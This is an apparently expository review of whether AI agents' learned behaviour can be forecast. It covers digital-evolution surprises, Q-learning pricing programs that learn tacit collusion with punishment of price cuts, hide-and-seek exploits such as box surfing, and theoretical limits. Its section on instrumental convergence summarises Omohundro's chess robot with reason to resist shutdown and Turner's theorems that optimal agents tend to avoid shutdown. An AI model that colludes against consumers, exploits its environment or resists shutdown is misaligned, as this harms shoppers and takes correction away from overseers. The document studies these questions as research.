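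In Capture the Flag, the reward for winning is rare and comes late, so each agent in the population also learned its own internal reward signal. This complicates any forecast from the rules alone, because the rules don't specify what a particular agent was learning to seek.

### Why a list of surprises gives no rate

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital-evolution mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The submissions can't show how frequent surprises are without a count of all the experiments, though Lehman and colleagues describe them as common and widespread. Ninety surprises would mean about one in every eleven experiments if there were 1,000 experiments in total, but fewer than one in a thousand if there were 100,000.

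Such an appeal misses cases in which the creatures walked as intended, and also forecasting errors in which researchers expected a behaviour that never appeared. Thomas Ray thought he might have to tinker for years before his self-copying programs did anything interesting, but they produced parasites, and defences against parasites, in the first run that didn't crash. His story was included in the collection. A researcher who expected parasites within a week and gave up after three years would have made an equally bad forecast, but would have had no amusing story to submit.

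Other omissions make surprises look rarer than they are. Researchers who find a bug usually fix it and start again, and journals expect a report of the final, successful experiment. Some researchers don't recognise that a result is surprising. Carole Knibbe found that the size of her simulated genomes, including the parts that did nothing, depended on the mutation rate. She thought this trivial until a colleague told her that no model had predicted it for those parts. Nobody knows how many cases each kind of omission leaves out, so the count can't be corrected.

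Surprise also depends on the person. Lehman and colleagues define it as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. They rightly warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look naive, since the sum about a toppling tower is easy to do after somebody has watched one topple. But it is rarely clear from the anecdotes whether anyone had looked for loopholes beforehand.

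Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but repeated experiments give firmer numbers. Richard Lenski and colleagues bred many separate populations of digital organisms to see whether they would evolve the ability to tell whether two numbers are equal. About half did, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. A forecaster can therefore give roughly even odds that the next population will evolve the ability, but has little basis for predicting its code. A list of successes can't supply such odds, and neither can the 2026 collection of 26 AI surprises that included the fleeing hiders.

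### Programs that learn to set prices

Pricing programs offer the same kind of count, and their behaviour affects anyone who shops. Sellers collude when they keep prices high together instead of undercutting each other. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without any agreement or communication. Competition law is hard to apply to it because the law mostly targets explicit agreements.

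Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would collude if rewarded only for their own profit. In the basic version, two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. If each seller considered only the current period when setting its best price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge a little over 1.9. The sellers choose simultaneously from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above the monopoly price.

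Each seller uses Q-learning, one of the oldest methods of reinforcement learning. It remembers both prices from the previous period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every situation and every price it could charge next, it keeps an estimate, *Q*, of all future profit, or 3,375 numbers in total. After each period it updates one of them:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [ *r* + γ × best *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

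Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price charged, *r* the profit just earned and *s*′ the situation that follows. "Best" means the highest estimate among the prices *a*′ available in *s*′. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much the latest experience counts, and γ is the discount factor, 0.95 in this experiment. If an estimate is 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, the best estimate in the next situation is 5.20 and α is 0.15, then the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

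At first the sellers pick prices at random. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the chance of a random price falls to about 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. A session ends when neither seller's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods. The team ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the result by the profit gain:

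profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition and 100 per cent means perfect collusion. The average gain was 85 per cent in the main version and stayed between 70 and 90 per cent when the team tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random exploration.

### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers that learn badly may also charge too much. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce. The firms produced less than competitive firms would, which raises prices. But the reduction was even larger for firms with no memory and no concern for the future. Such firms can't threaten one another, so their high prices probably came from poor learning.

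Calvano and colleagues therefore tested whether the sellers punished price cuts. After the sellers had settled down, they forced one to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. Suppose both had been charging 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.51. In the next period the other drops to about 1.54 on average, and the one that cut first charges about 1.56. Both then raise their prices, and in most cases they return to their original levels within five to seven periods. The cut reduces the first seller's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent. More than 95 per cent of such cuts were unprofitable.

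After a small price cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as a punishment, but not as a simple drift back to the resting point. The sellers also priced almost competitively when they had no memory, which made punishment impossible, or when they gave little weight to future profits, which made it pointless. In about half of the sessions, each seller's strategy was an exact best response to the other's, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 per cent.

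| Change to the main version | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| One seller keeps leaving and returning | Below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

The last figure is close to competition, because a grid of only 15 prices can by itself produce a gain of up to 12 per cent. The result for four sellers is more striking, because in early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four. Some later experiments found more of it, but a forecaster who relied on the early ones would have expected collusion to vanish in the larger markets.

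### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

The most common practical objection is that these programs learn far too slowly. With mid-range settings, a session took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If real sellers changed their prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years, during which costs, products and competitors would all change. Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale is an open issue, but point out that profits start to rise long before the sellers settle, and that companies can train their programs in simulation before using them.

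Training in simulation only partly prepares sellers to collude with new partners, because each pair works out its own arrangement. When the team matched trained sellers with new partners, the average profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. The sellers learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time, though the gain was then somewhat lower than before.

The results do not depend heavily on the settings, but Calvano and colleagues chose the range of settings they tested. They left out programs that explore very little, on the grounds that these would learn badly, but a company in a hurry might use such a program. In the main experiments, both sellers also use the same method with the same settings. Coordination may be harder between different methods, and they list this as an open question.

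Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because firms don't usually disclose which pricing software they use and high prices have many innocent causes. Pricing programs are common, though. One study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market. Judging by their own experiment with new partners, an authority that paired the program with an unfamiliar rival and stopped the test early would measure a profit gain of around 20 per cent. It might then clear a program whose gain reaches 85 per cent with its usual competitor.

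### What economists had foreseen

Economists raised the possibility of collusion between algorithms before these results appeared. Bruno Salcedo argued in 2015 that it was inevitable, on the strong assumption that each program can occasionally read the other's code while that code stays fixed. Legal scholars and other economists debated the danger over the next three years, and in 2018 the Canadian and British competition authorities published papers on it. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Denicolò, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the same four economists, describes a widespread concern that algorithms might sustain collusion better than people can. The working paper *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018) had already described both the high prices and the punishments found in the experiments.

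| Target of the forecast | What economists expected | What the programs did |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Profits possibly above the competitive level, with no figure | 70 to 90 per cent of the way to monopoly profit |
| Kind of strategy | High prices backed by punishment of price cuts | The same |
| Exact strategy | Several textbook candidates | A mild price war and a gradual recovery, different in each session |
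| Timing | No general forecast | Hundreds of thousands of periods or more |
| End point | No guarantee that the programs would settle at all | Nearly all settled, at different prices |

They predicted the kind of strategy correctly, and their forecast was better than any on record for box surfing. They named the behaviour and its mechanism, and specified when the behaviour should disappear. The forecast was also risky, since many economists thought tacit collusion extremely difficult for people to achieve. But it had some precedent in Waltman and Kaymak's simulations, which were already ten years old.

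They predicted the direction of the score but not the amount, and they did not predict the exact strategy. The standard textbook threat is grim trigger, in which a seller responds to a single price cut by keeping prices low forever, but it never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that sellers trying random prices would soon set off such a threat by accident and be stuck with low profits, so only forgiving strategies survive the learning period. A theorist who had considered the learning process as well as the game could have ruled out grim trigger in advance.

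Even then, the details would have remained uncertain. Only 28 per cent of sessions in the main version ended with both sellers charging the same constant price. In 37 per cent they settled on two different prices, and in the rest the prices cycled, usually over two periods. The sellers were identical at the start, so these differences came from chance events during learning.

One result also contradicted a firm theoretical prediction, that sellers collude less when they care less about the future. Profit gains fell steadily as Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, but rose slightly below that. The team thinks this is because the discount factor also affects how quickly new experience replaces old in the Q-learning formula, so lowering it made the sellers worse learners as well as less patient.

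The economists succeeded because they used a theory of what any patient, competent sellers could sustain, whether human or software. They could not predict a specific price because the same theory allows many. Under the folk theorem of repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including many prices between the competitive and monopoly levels.

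## What theory says can and cannot be worked out in advance

Some economists asked what competent players would do, and so foresaw that pricing programs might collude. Asking the same about hide-and-seek gives the right strategies in the right order, but only if the forecaster starts with a complete list of what the players can do. Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have argued that some learned behaviour is impossible to predict. Each of their arguments applies only to some of the things a forecaster might try to predict, so they rule out less than people often suppose.

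### A payoff table for hide-and-seek

The numbers in this table are made up for illustration. Each is the hiders' average score, which can range from −10 to +10. The seekers get the negative of that score, so they do better when the hiders' score is low.

| Hiders' strategy | Seekers chase | Seekers use a ramp | Seekers surf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | −6 | −4 | −3 |
| Fort | 8 | −6 | −4 |
| Fort with ramps locked | 7 | 6 | −5 |
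| Fort with everything locked | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Locking objects takes time, so against seekers who only chase, the more elaborate forts score slightly worse than a plain one. Seekers can still sometimes use ramps and surfing against hiders who try to prevent them, because some teams don't finish locking. In the real experiment, Baker and colleagues found that teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes during preparation than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

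If the hiders start by running, the seekers' best response is to chase, which holds the hiders to −6. Against chasing, the hiders do best with a plain fort (8). The seekers' best response to a fort is a ramp (−6), and the hiders' best response to ramps is to lock them (6). The seekers then do best by surfing (−5), and the hiders reply by locking everything (3). The seekers then have nothing better than surfing, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium. The six strategies emerged in this order in the experiment.

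Without the "surf" column, the same reasoning ends at ramp defence. The seekers keep trying ramps, because a hider score of 6 is better for them than 7, and the hiders keep locking only the ramps, because locking everything would lower their score from 6 to 4. The designers thought they had built a game without surfing, and for that game they were right that development would stop here.

A forecaster doesn't need precise numbers for this, since only their order within each row and column matters. But that order can depend on practical details. If locking everything took no time, the hiders might do it in their first fort and skip the plain fort and ramp defence. The table also doesn't show how long each step takes, because waits of 10 million and 270 million games each count as one step.

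The greater difficulty is completing the list of strategies. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) contrasts tic-tac-toe, which has 765 possible positions, with chess, which has about 10⁴⁷. A patient person could list everything that can happen in tic-tac-toe, and children soon learn to play it perfectly. Hide-and-seek is more like chess, but without the short list of legal moves. The forecaster has to think up the strategies that form the rows and columns, and one missing column was enough to make the designers' forecast wrong.

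### Best responses that go in circles

Changing a single payoff can also make a chain of best responses loop instead of ending. Suppose the hiders always finish locking everything, so that the payoff when the seekers surf is 6 instead of 3. The seekers then do better by returning to ramps (4). The hiders respond by locking only the ramps (6), the seekers surf again, and the hiders lock everything again.

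Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, calculated how common such loops are by filling in payoff tables at random. They found that loops become more common as players have more moves and their interests conflict more. With 10 moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7 per cent of games have no loop.

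They estimate how often play will fail to settle from the payoff table alone:

*F* = *C* / (*C* + *n*₁)

Here *n*₁ is the number of stable end points and *C* is the total length of the loops, counting a loop's length as the number of moves each player makes in it. A game with one end point and one loop in which each player alternates between two moves gives 2/3. The original hide-and-seek table gives 0 and the altered one gives 1. Pangallo and colleagues tested the estimate on six learning methods in 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player. It predicted the rate of failure fairly well for all six, with a weighted *R*² above 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect fit. However, some methods occasionally failed to settle in games without loops.

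The order in which players adjust also matters. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) proves that best responses lead to a stable end point in almost no large games if players take turns in a fixed order, but in almost all large games that have one if the order is random.

These results help forecast the end point because they show when to expect one at all. But they describe tables of random numbers rather than games that people designed. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether designed games are unusual. To apply the formula to hide-and-seek before training, a forecaster would also have needed to know about surfing and how often small teams run out of time.

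### Behaviour that only a simulation reveals

Some philosophers and scientists think that certain systems have no shortcut of this kind. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's rules and starting conditions but can be derived only by simulation. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are.

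In Conway's Game of Life, the R pentomino, a starting pattern of five living cells, grows and throws off debris in all directions. Nobody knows how to work out from the rules, without running it, whether it will grow forever. When run, it settles down after 1,103 steps, in an area of 51 by 109 cells. Each round of a training run also depends on the previous one, and nobody has a formula that predicts the 380-millionth game of hide-and-seek from the first.

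Bedau grants that anyone with the rules and the starting conditions can, in principle, predict such behaviour with certainty by running the simulation. He adds that some people would not call this a prediction, because the forecaster learns the result only by watching it happen. The distinction matters in practice for hide-and-seek, because someone could predict what the agents will do by training them in an identical simulator, but this would not help anyone who had to decide whether to start the first run.

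Weakly emergent behaviour can also follow simple statistical laws. A glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. A person generally has to run a particular random pattern to find out whether it will soon produce a glider. But most random patterns do, and anyone who has run enough of them can estimate how likely the next one is to do so. Researchers can likewise use repeated training runs to estimate how likely a strategy is to appear, even if nobody can follow how training produces it.

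In another of Bedau's examples, a theory predicted emergent behaviour before the experiment. Norman Packard had built a model in which simulated creatures search for food and pass on their strategies with mutations. When the mutation rate was fixed, the population did best at rates just below the point where its genes became disorderly. Bedau and his colleagues reasoned that if the creatures could inherit their mutation rates, evolution should push those rates into the region around this point, roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the experiment confirmed this. When the researchers scrambled every creature's strategy, mutation rates rose while the population relearned how to find food, then fell again, as the theory implied. The direction of these changes was predictable even though nobody could have predicted the individual creatures' strategies.

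Bedau's definition is hard to apply because it requires that no shortcut exists, and people usually know only that they haven't found one. He admits that he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks one. *Emergence and Simulation* (2009) investigates whether there is a clear line between simulations and other derivations, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* takes up the objection that the concept is about people's knowledge, not about the system itself. Forecasters have reason to take this objection seriously, because in 2024 the exploration of the single-goal robot arm looked like something that only training could reveal, and a year later theorists could derive much of it from the loss.

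### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram makes a similar claim about how much work prediction takes. A process is computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes at least as much work as going through all of them. Wolfram suggested that many natural processes are like this and that this is why complex systems are hard to understand.

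He based the idea largely on cellular automata, a class of systems that includes the Game of Life. The simplest kind has a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values can be combined in eight ways, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row.

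Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that forecasters rarely need to track every cell. They tried to replace each automaton with a coarser one that tracks groups of cells, and succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces an irregular pattern. But if one divides the row into groups of three and counts a group as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the groups follow a very simple rule, in which a group stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. A forecaster can therefore work out that a stretch of ten groups that are all 1 will lose a group at each end every three steps and disappear after 15, without following the irregular pattern around it.

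The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the coarser descriptions contain almost no information. Rule 110 is the only one of these rules that anyone had proved irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld's simple description of it tracks one five-cell pattern, which the rule can never produce, and predicts that the pattern will be absent after the first step. They themselves call these dynamics trivial. They also couldn't simplify 16 rules, and don't know whether this was because of limited computing power or something deeper.

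Nevertheless, their argument explains why the payoff table works. A strategy such as "fort" is a coarse description of thousands of small movements by several agents. The table leaves out those movements and still puts the strategies in the right order. Weak emergence and irreducibility therefore mainly make it hard to forecast the exact strategy and when it will appear. Forecasting the score or the kind of strategy may still be possible, but a useful coarse description may not exist, or nobody may find it before training.

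### No test that works for every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that people sometimes cite as proof that nobody can predict an AI system. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If a perfect detector for box surfing existed, it could determine from any agent's code whether the agent would ever surf. For any program X, we could write an agent that stands still while it runs X, then surfs as soon as X finishes. This agent surfs only if X finishes, so the detector could also be used to determine whether X ever finishes. Since no procedure can do that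 for every X, the perfect detector cannot exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) both use the theorem to argue that no general procedure can verify whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on requiring the procedure to work for every possible program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not rule out deciding particular cases.

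In a philosophical essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use calculators to make the same point. No procedure can determine for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators because they need to understand only the one they are building. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still treat the theorem as a warning, because a highly intelligent system can probably run any program, and a 2023 result shows that language models with an external memory already can. They therefore think that whoever builds such a system has to show that it belongs to a predictable class.

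Running the program will show whether box surfing appears in the first 500 million games of a particular training run, because every game stops after 240 steps and training stops after a set number of games. Rice's theorem does not apply to that question. It matters more for forecasts of the end point with no time limit, such as a claim that agents will never develop another strategy. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for all games and all agents.

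### Chaos in learning

Chaos is a more direct obstacle, because it can affect a particular game with known rules. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so even a perfect model soon gives wrong answers unless its starting data are also perfect. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found chaos in rock-paper-scissors in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*.

Their two players use an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which each gradually plays a move more often if it earns more than the player's current average. The game is zero-sum, and in some versions a tie is slightly good for one player and equally bad for the other. When ties are worth nothing, the players' strategies cycle regularly. When a tie is worth 0.25, whether learning is regular or chaotic depends on the players' starting strategies. In five of the starting points that Sato and colleagues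 examined, learning was chaotic when the first player initially chose paper 1, 2 or 3 per cent of the time and regular when the figure was 4 or 5 per cent.

The Lyapunov exponent λ (lambda) measures how fast an error grows:

error at time *t* ≈ starting error × e^(λ*t*)

In the case that started with 1 per cent, λ was about 0.049, so errors double roughly every 14 units of time. Somebody who knew the players' starting strategies to within one part in a million could forecast their play for about 280 units. Knowing the strategies a thousand times more precisely would extend that to only about 420.

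The long-run average score, however, is easy to predict, because on every one of these learning paths the players average the same payoff as at the Nash equilibrium. Their scores at any given moment can be far from that average, and chaos rules out a long-range forecast of what a player will do at a particular time.

Galla and Farmer examined larger games, with 50 moves per player and random payoffs. Their players keep a running figure for each move's attraction and choose moves with high figures more often:

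new attraction = (1 − α) × old attraction + payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves

The parameter α sets how quickly players forget. With a high α, in games close to zero-sum, the players' strategies usually stopped changing. With a low α, in games where one player's payoffs were only weakly related to the other's, the strategies kept changing, often chaotically. Some of this chaos involved so many independent directions of change that an observer could not forecast it from past behaviour with any realistic amount of data.

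Galla and Farmer also mapped where learning is stable and where it is chaotic. They write that people can use the map to predict the type of learning in advance, from how close the game is to zero-sum and how long the players remember. Designers could use such a map to avoid the unpredictable regions. But the map is specific to one learning rule, so being zero-sum is not enough to place hide-and-seek on it. The rock-paper-scissors game was also zero-sum, and its players' learning was sometimes chaotic because their rule kept all past results in memory.

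Much of the early evidence for chaos came from numerical simulation. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) reviews the later proofs, the first of which covered a game with only two players and two strategies. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) also found that chaos is possible in games this small, but acknowledges that real players would probably change how they learn as the game went on. Deep reinforcement learning differs from these idealised rules, and successful self-play systems usually train against many past opponents. The three published hide-and-seek runs passed through the same six stages from different random seeds, so any chaos in the details didn't change the order of the strategies.

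*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research project AI Impacts, explains that no intelligence can plan far ahead in pinball once the ball has bounced more than a few times, whereas a better chess player can always see further. Poor forecasts of learned behaviour may come from either kind of difficulty. Better methods would help if the forecaster had overlooked something, as with box surfing, but they would not help predict which of two chaotic players will throw rock at a distant moment.

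### Too many equilibria

Even when learning settles down, theory may allow so many equilibria that it gives little guidance about which one to expect. The folk theorem concerns games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to.

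Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a day at the competitive price and 10 a day if both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the high price earns 15 that day, but then its rival charges the competitive price forever. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the high price pays if

10 / (1 − γ) ≥ 15 + 5γ / (1 − γ)

which works out at γ ≥ 0.5. Now suppose they agree on a middle price, at which each earns 8 and a seller could earn 12 by undercutting. The same calculation gives γ ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57. If γ is 0.95, the high price, the middle price and the competitive price are all equilibria. The theorem provides no reason to expect one of them more than another.

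A forecaster can rule out some outcomes by asking which equilibria a learning program could reach. In the pricing experiments, this would have excluded grim trigger, the strategy of permanent punishment, but left many prices possible.

The folk theorem doesn't cause this difficulty in a two-player zero-sum game, where neither side can offer the other anything for cooperating. All equilibria of a finite game of this type give the same score, even if their strategies differ. If each hide-and-seek team counts as a single player, the game has one equilibrium score, although nobody can calculate it without knowing all the strategies. Within a team, two hiders can each fetch the box nearest to them or always divide the work in some other way, and either habit may be stable once formed. Having many equilibria therefore makes the exact strategy hard to predict and, in games that are not zero-sum,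 the score as well.

### Predicting a more capable system

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than themselves, even if they know its goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict every decision of such a system could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent. He repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

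The proof's weak step is inferring that anyone who can predict a system's decisions could also make them unaided. Someone who doesn't know how to play Go can predict every move a Go program will make by running a copy of it with the same random seed. The proof is more convincing when applied to people who have only their own reasoning to go on, but *On Controllability of AI* concedes that even their statistical predictions can be better than chance.

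Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more careful argument, in an essay for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, that no fairly simple procedure can predict with certainty whether an intelligent system will act safely. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If such a procedure existed, the system could apply it to itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

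They acknowledge that their starting assumption is an intuition they cannot prove. They also accept that the argument fails against forecasts that give probabilities, since people can often predict their own choices with high confidence. One of them, for example, can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. But they argue that when the stakes are very high, a probability is of little use without a reliable margin of error, and that nobody has a method for providing one.

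A prediction procedure might also avoid this problem by needing more computing power than the system has, or by depending on information the system cannot see. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider both options and find neither promising. They doubt that anyone knows how to build a system that can learn flexibly but cannot learn to use such a procedure. They also worry that a sufficiently complex predictor would itself be an intelligent system that somebody has to predict. This worry is reasonable for machines that can reason about their own code, but it matters less for a network that only learns to push boxes.

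The argument also can't explain the surprises in hide-and-seek, because those agents were far less intelligent than the people who built them. The designers missed box surfing because they had overlooked a feature of their simulator. If great intelligence makes prediction harder, it adds to this more ordinary problem. The argument challenges certainty about a system's exact actions, or about whether it will ever do one particular harmful thing, but has little bearing on approximate forecasts of its score or the kind of strategy it will use.

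### Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that some forecasts get easier as a system becomes more capable. A weak chess player who watches a grandmaster play a beginner can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could do so unaided would play at least as well. But the weak player can confidently predict who will win. In a 2008 line that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky contrasts this "creative unpredictability" with the noise of a random number generator, which would also produce unpredictable moves, but ones that don't lead towards any particular outcome.

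Chess ratings put numbers on such a forecast. In the Elo system, a player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player rated 400 points higher should win about 91 per cent of the points, and one rated 800 points higher about 99 per cent. The forecaster needs no knowledge of openings or tactics.

This forecasts the score, and it requires two things that are often missing. One is a difference in strength between the two sides, which self-play is designed to remove. In hide-and-seek, the advantage changed sides whenever one team found a new strategy, so knowing that both teams were improving wasn't enough to predict which would be ahead after 400 million games.

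It also requires knowing what the system is trying to achieve. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a version of the AlphaGo argument in which it is enough to know that each move brings DeepMind's Go program closer to winning. They call the argument fallacious when people use it to show that an AI system is safe, because it assumes that they know the system's goals. If "goal" is a summary of what the system tends to do, the forecaster has to predict its behaviour before knowing its goal. If the goal is something the system has learned, the forecaster may misidentify it. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. When it leaves the maze and gets some red paint, it starts painting the floor, because it had learned to seek red floors rather than to solve mazes.

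The objection is strong when a system moves to a new setting, but weaker when it stays in the game where it trained. A Go program that has won thousands of games will very probably win the next one against a weak player, whatever goal it has learned. This forecast rests on a record of wins under the same rules, so extending it to a different task would be risky.

### Sub-goals that serve almost any purpose

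Other theorists have tried to predict what capable agents will do to reach their goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems with very different purposes would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this tendency instrumental convergence. One of Omohundro's examples is a robot built to play chess. It can't win games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist, even though its designers didn't give it that aim.

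The argument predicts a kind of strategy, and a simplified version of the argument works rather well on hide-and-seek. A forecaster could ask what would help the hiders regardless of what the seekers were planning. One answer is to take control of every movable object, which would defeat even tricks the forecaster hadn't thought of. This is the sixth strategy, and the forecaster could have predicted it without knowing that seekers can surf. But the forecaster would have found it difficult to predict when the hiders would adopt it. In the payoff table without surfing, locking everything is worse than locking only the ramps, because the extra work takes time and prevents nothing.

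In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that make part of Omohundro's idea precise. They measure an agent's power in a situation by the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In a small example, an agent can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, to a junction with three rooms, and it then stays in whichever room it picks. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the shut-down state and the three rooms. In 18 of them, or 75 per cent, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so an agent that cares mainly about the long run should go right. With 99 rooms, it should go right in 99 per cent of the possible assignments.

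The theorems use the same kind of counting but cover much more general layouts. For most ways of rearranging the rewards, the best policy keeps more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The result does not assume that the agent values survival.

The assumptions it does need are demanding. The theorems concern a single agent that can see the complete state of an environment with a finite number of states. They also concern optimal policies, while training usually finds something less good. Turner himself has since warned against treating results about optimal policies as forecasts of what trained networks will do. People also don't choose rewards by shuffling them at random. If a designer gives the shut-down state the highest reward, the agent should go left, however many rooms there are on the right.

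On the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's analysis, the argument from random goals supports only part of Omohundro's list. He found that agents with such goals tend to favour choices that leave them more choices later, but he found no comparable general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves.

The humanoid that lunged at its target in the survival experiments shows that a particular objective can override the general tendency to keep options open. A humanoid has far fewer options lying on the floor than standing, but this one's objective gave it no reason to stay upright after reaching the target. A forecaster relying on the general tendency would have expected it to stay on its feet, but could have predicted the fall by reading the objective.

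## Scaling curves and sudden thresholds

Forecasters can sometimes use theory to predict what kind of strategy an agent will learn, but rarely how well it will play. Measurement is a better way to predict performance. Researchers train a series of small, cheap agents, plot how performance rises with size or training, and extend the trend to an agent that nobody has trained yet. These forecasts of an agent's score have often been accurate, but they don't predict which strategy it will learn.

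### Fitting a curve and extending it

A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to a resource, usually the number of adjustable parameters in a network, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation, which researchers call compute. For programs that play against each other, the usual formula is a power law:

playing strength = *k* × *X*^α

Here *X* is the resource, and *k* and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so if the power law holds, ratings rise by the same number of points each time the resource grows tenfold.

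Suppose a network with 10,000 parameters has a rating 350 points above one with 1,000. Then α is 350/400, or 0.875. A network with 100,000 parameters should be rated another 350 points higher and score about 88 per cent of the available points in games against the one with 10,000. Researchers use many more than two measurements. The best test is to leave the largest networks out of the fit and check whether their ratings fall on the fitted line. Even if they do, the trend may change for still larger networks.

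### Board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested how far such a forecast can extend using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them using about 700 million matches.

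As compute increased, the best rating on every board stayed at the level of random play, then climbed steadily, then levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points. Each step up in board size required seven times as much compute for perfect play, so the largest board needed nearly 118,000 times as much as the smallest. A formula with five fitted numbers described the results on all seven boards. When Jones fitted it only to the smaller boards, it predicted the results on the larger ones well, and the error shrank quickly with each board added to the fit.

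On the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Jones points out that a trivial game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player that draws twice as many numbers as its opponent wins two times out of three. Hex players may in effect be drawing strategies from a pool, with the better draw winning, though Jones cautions that the two results may agree by coincidence. If the idea is right, the score can be predicted without knowing what the strategies are.

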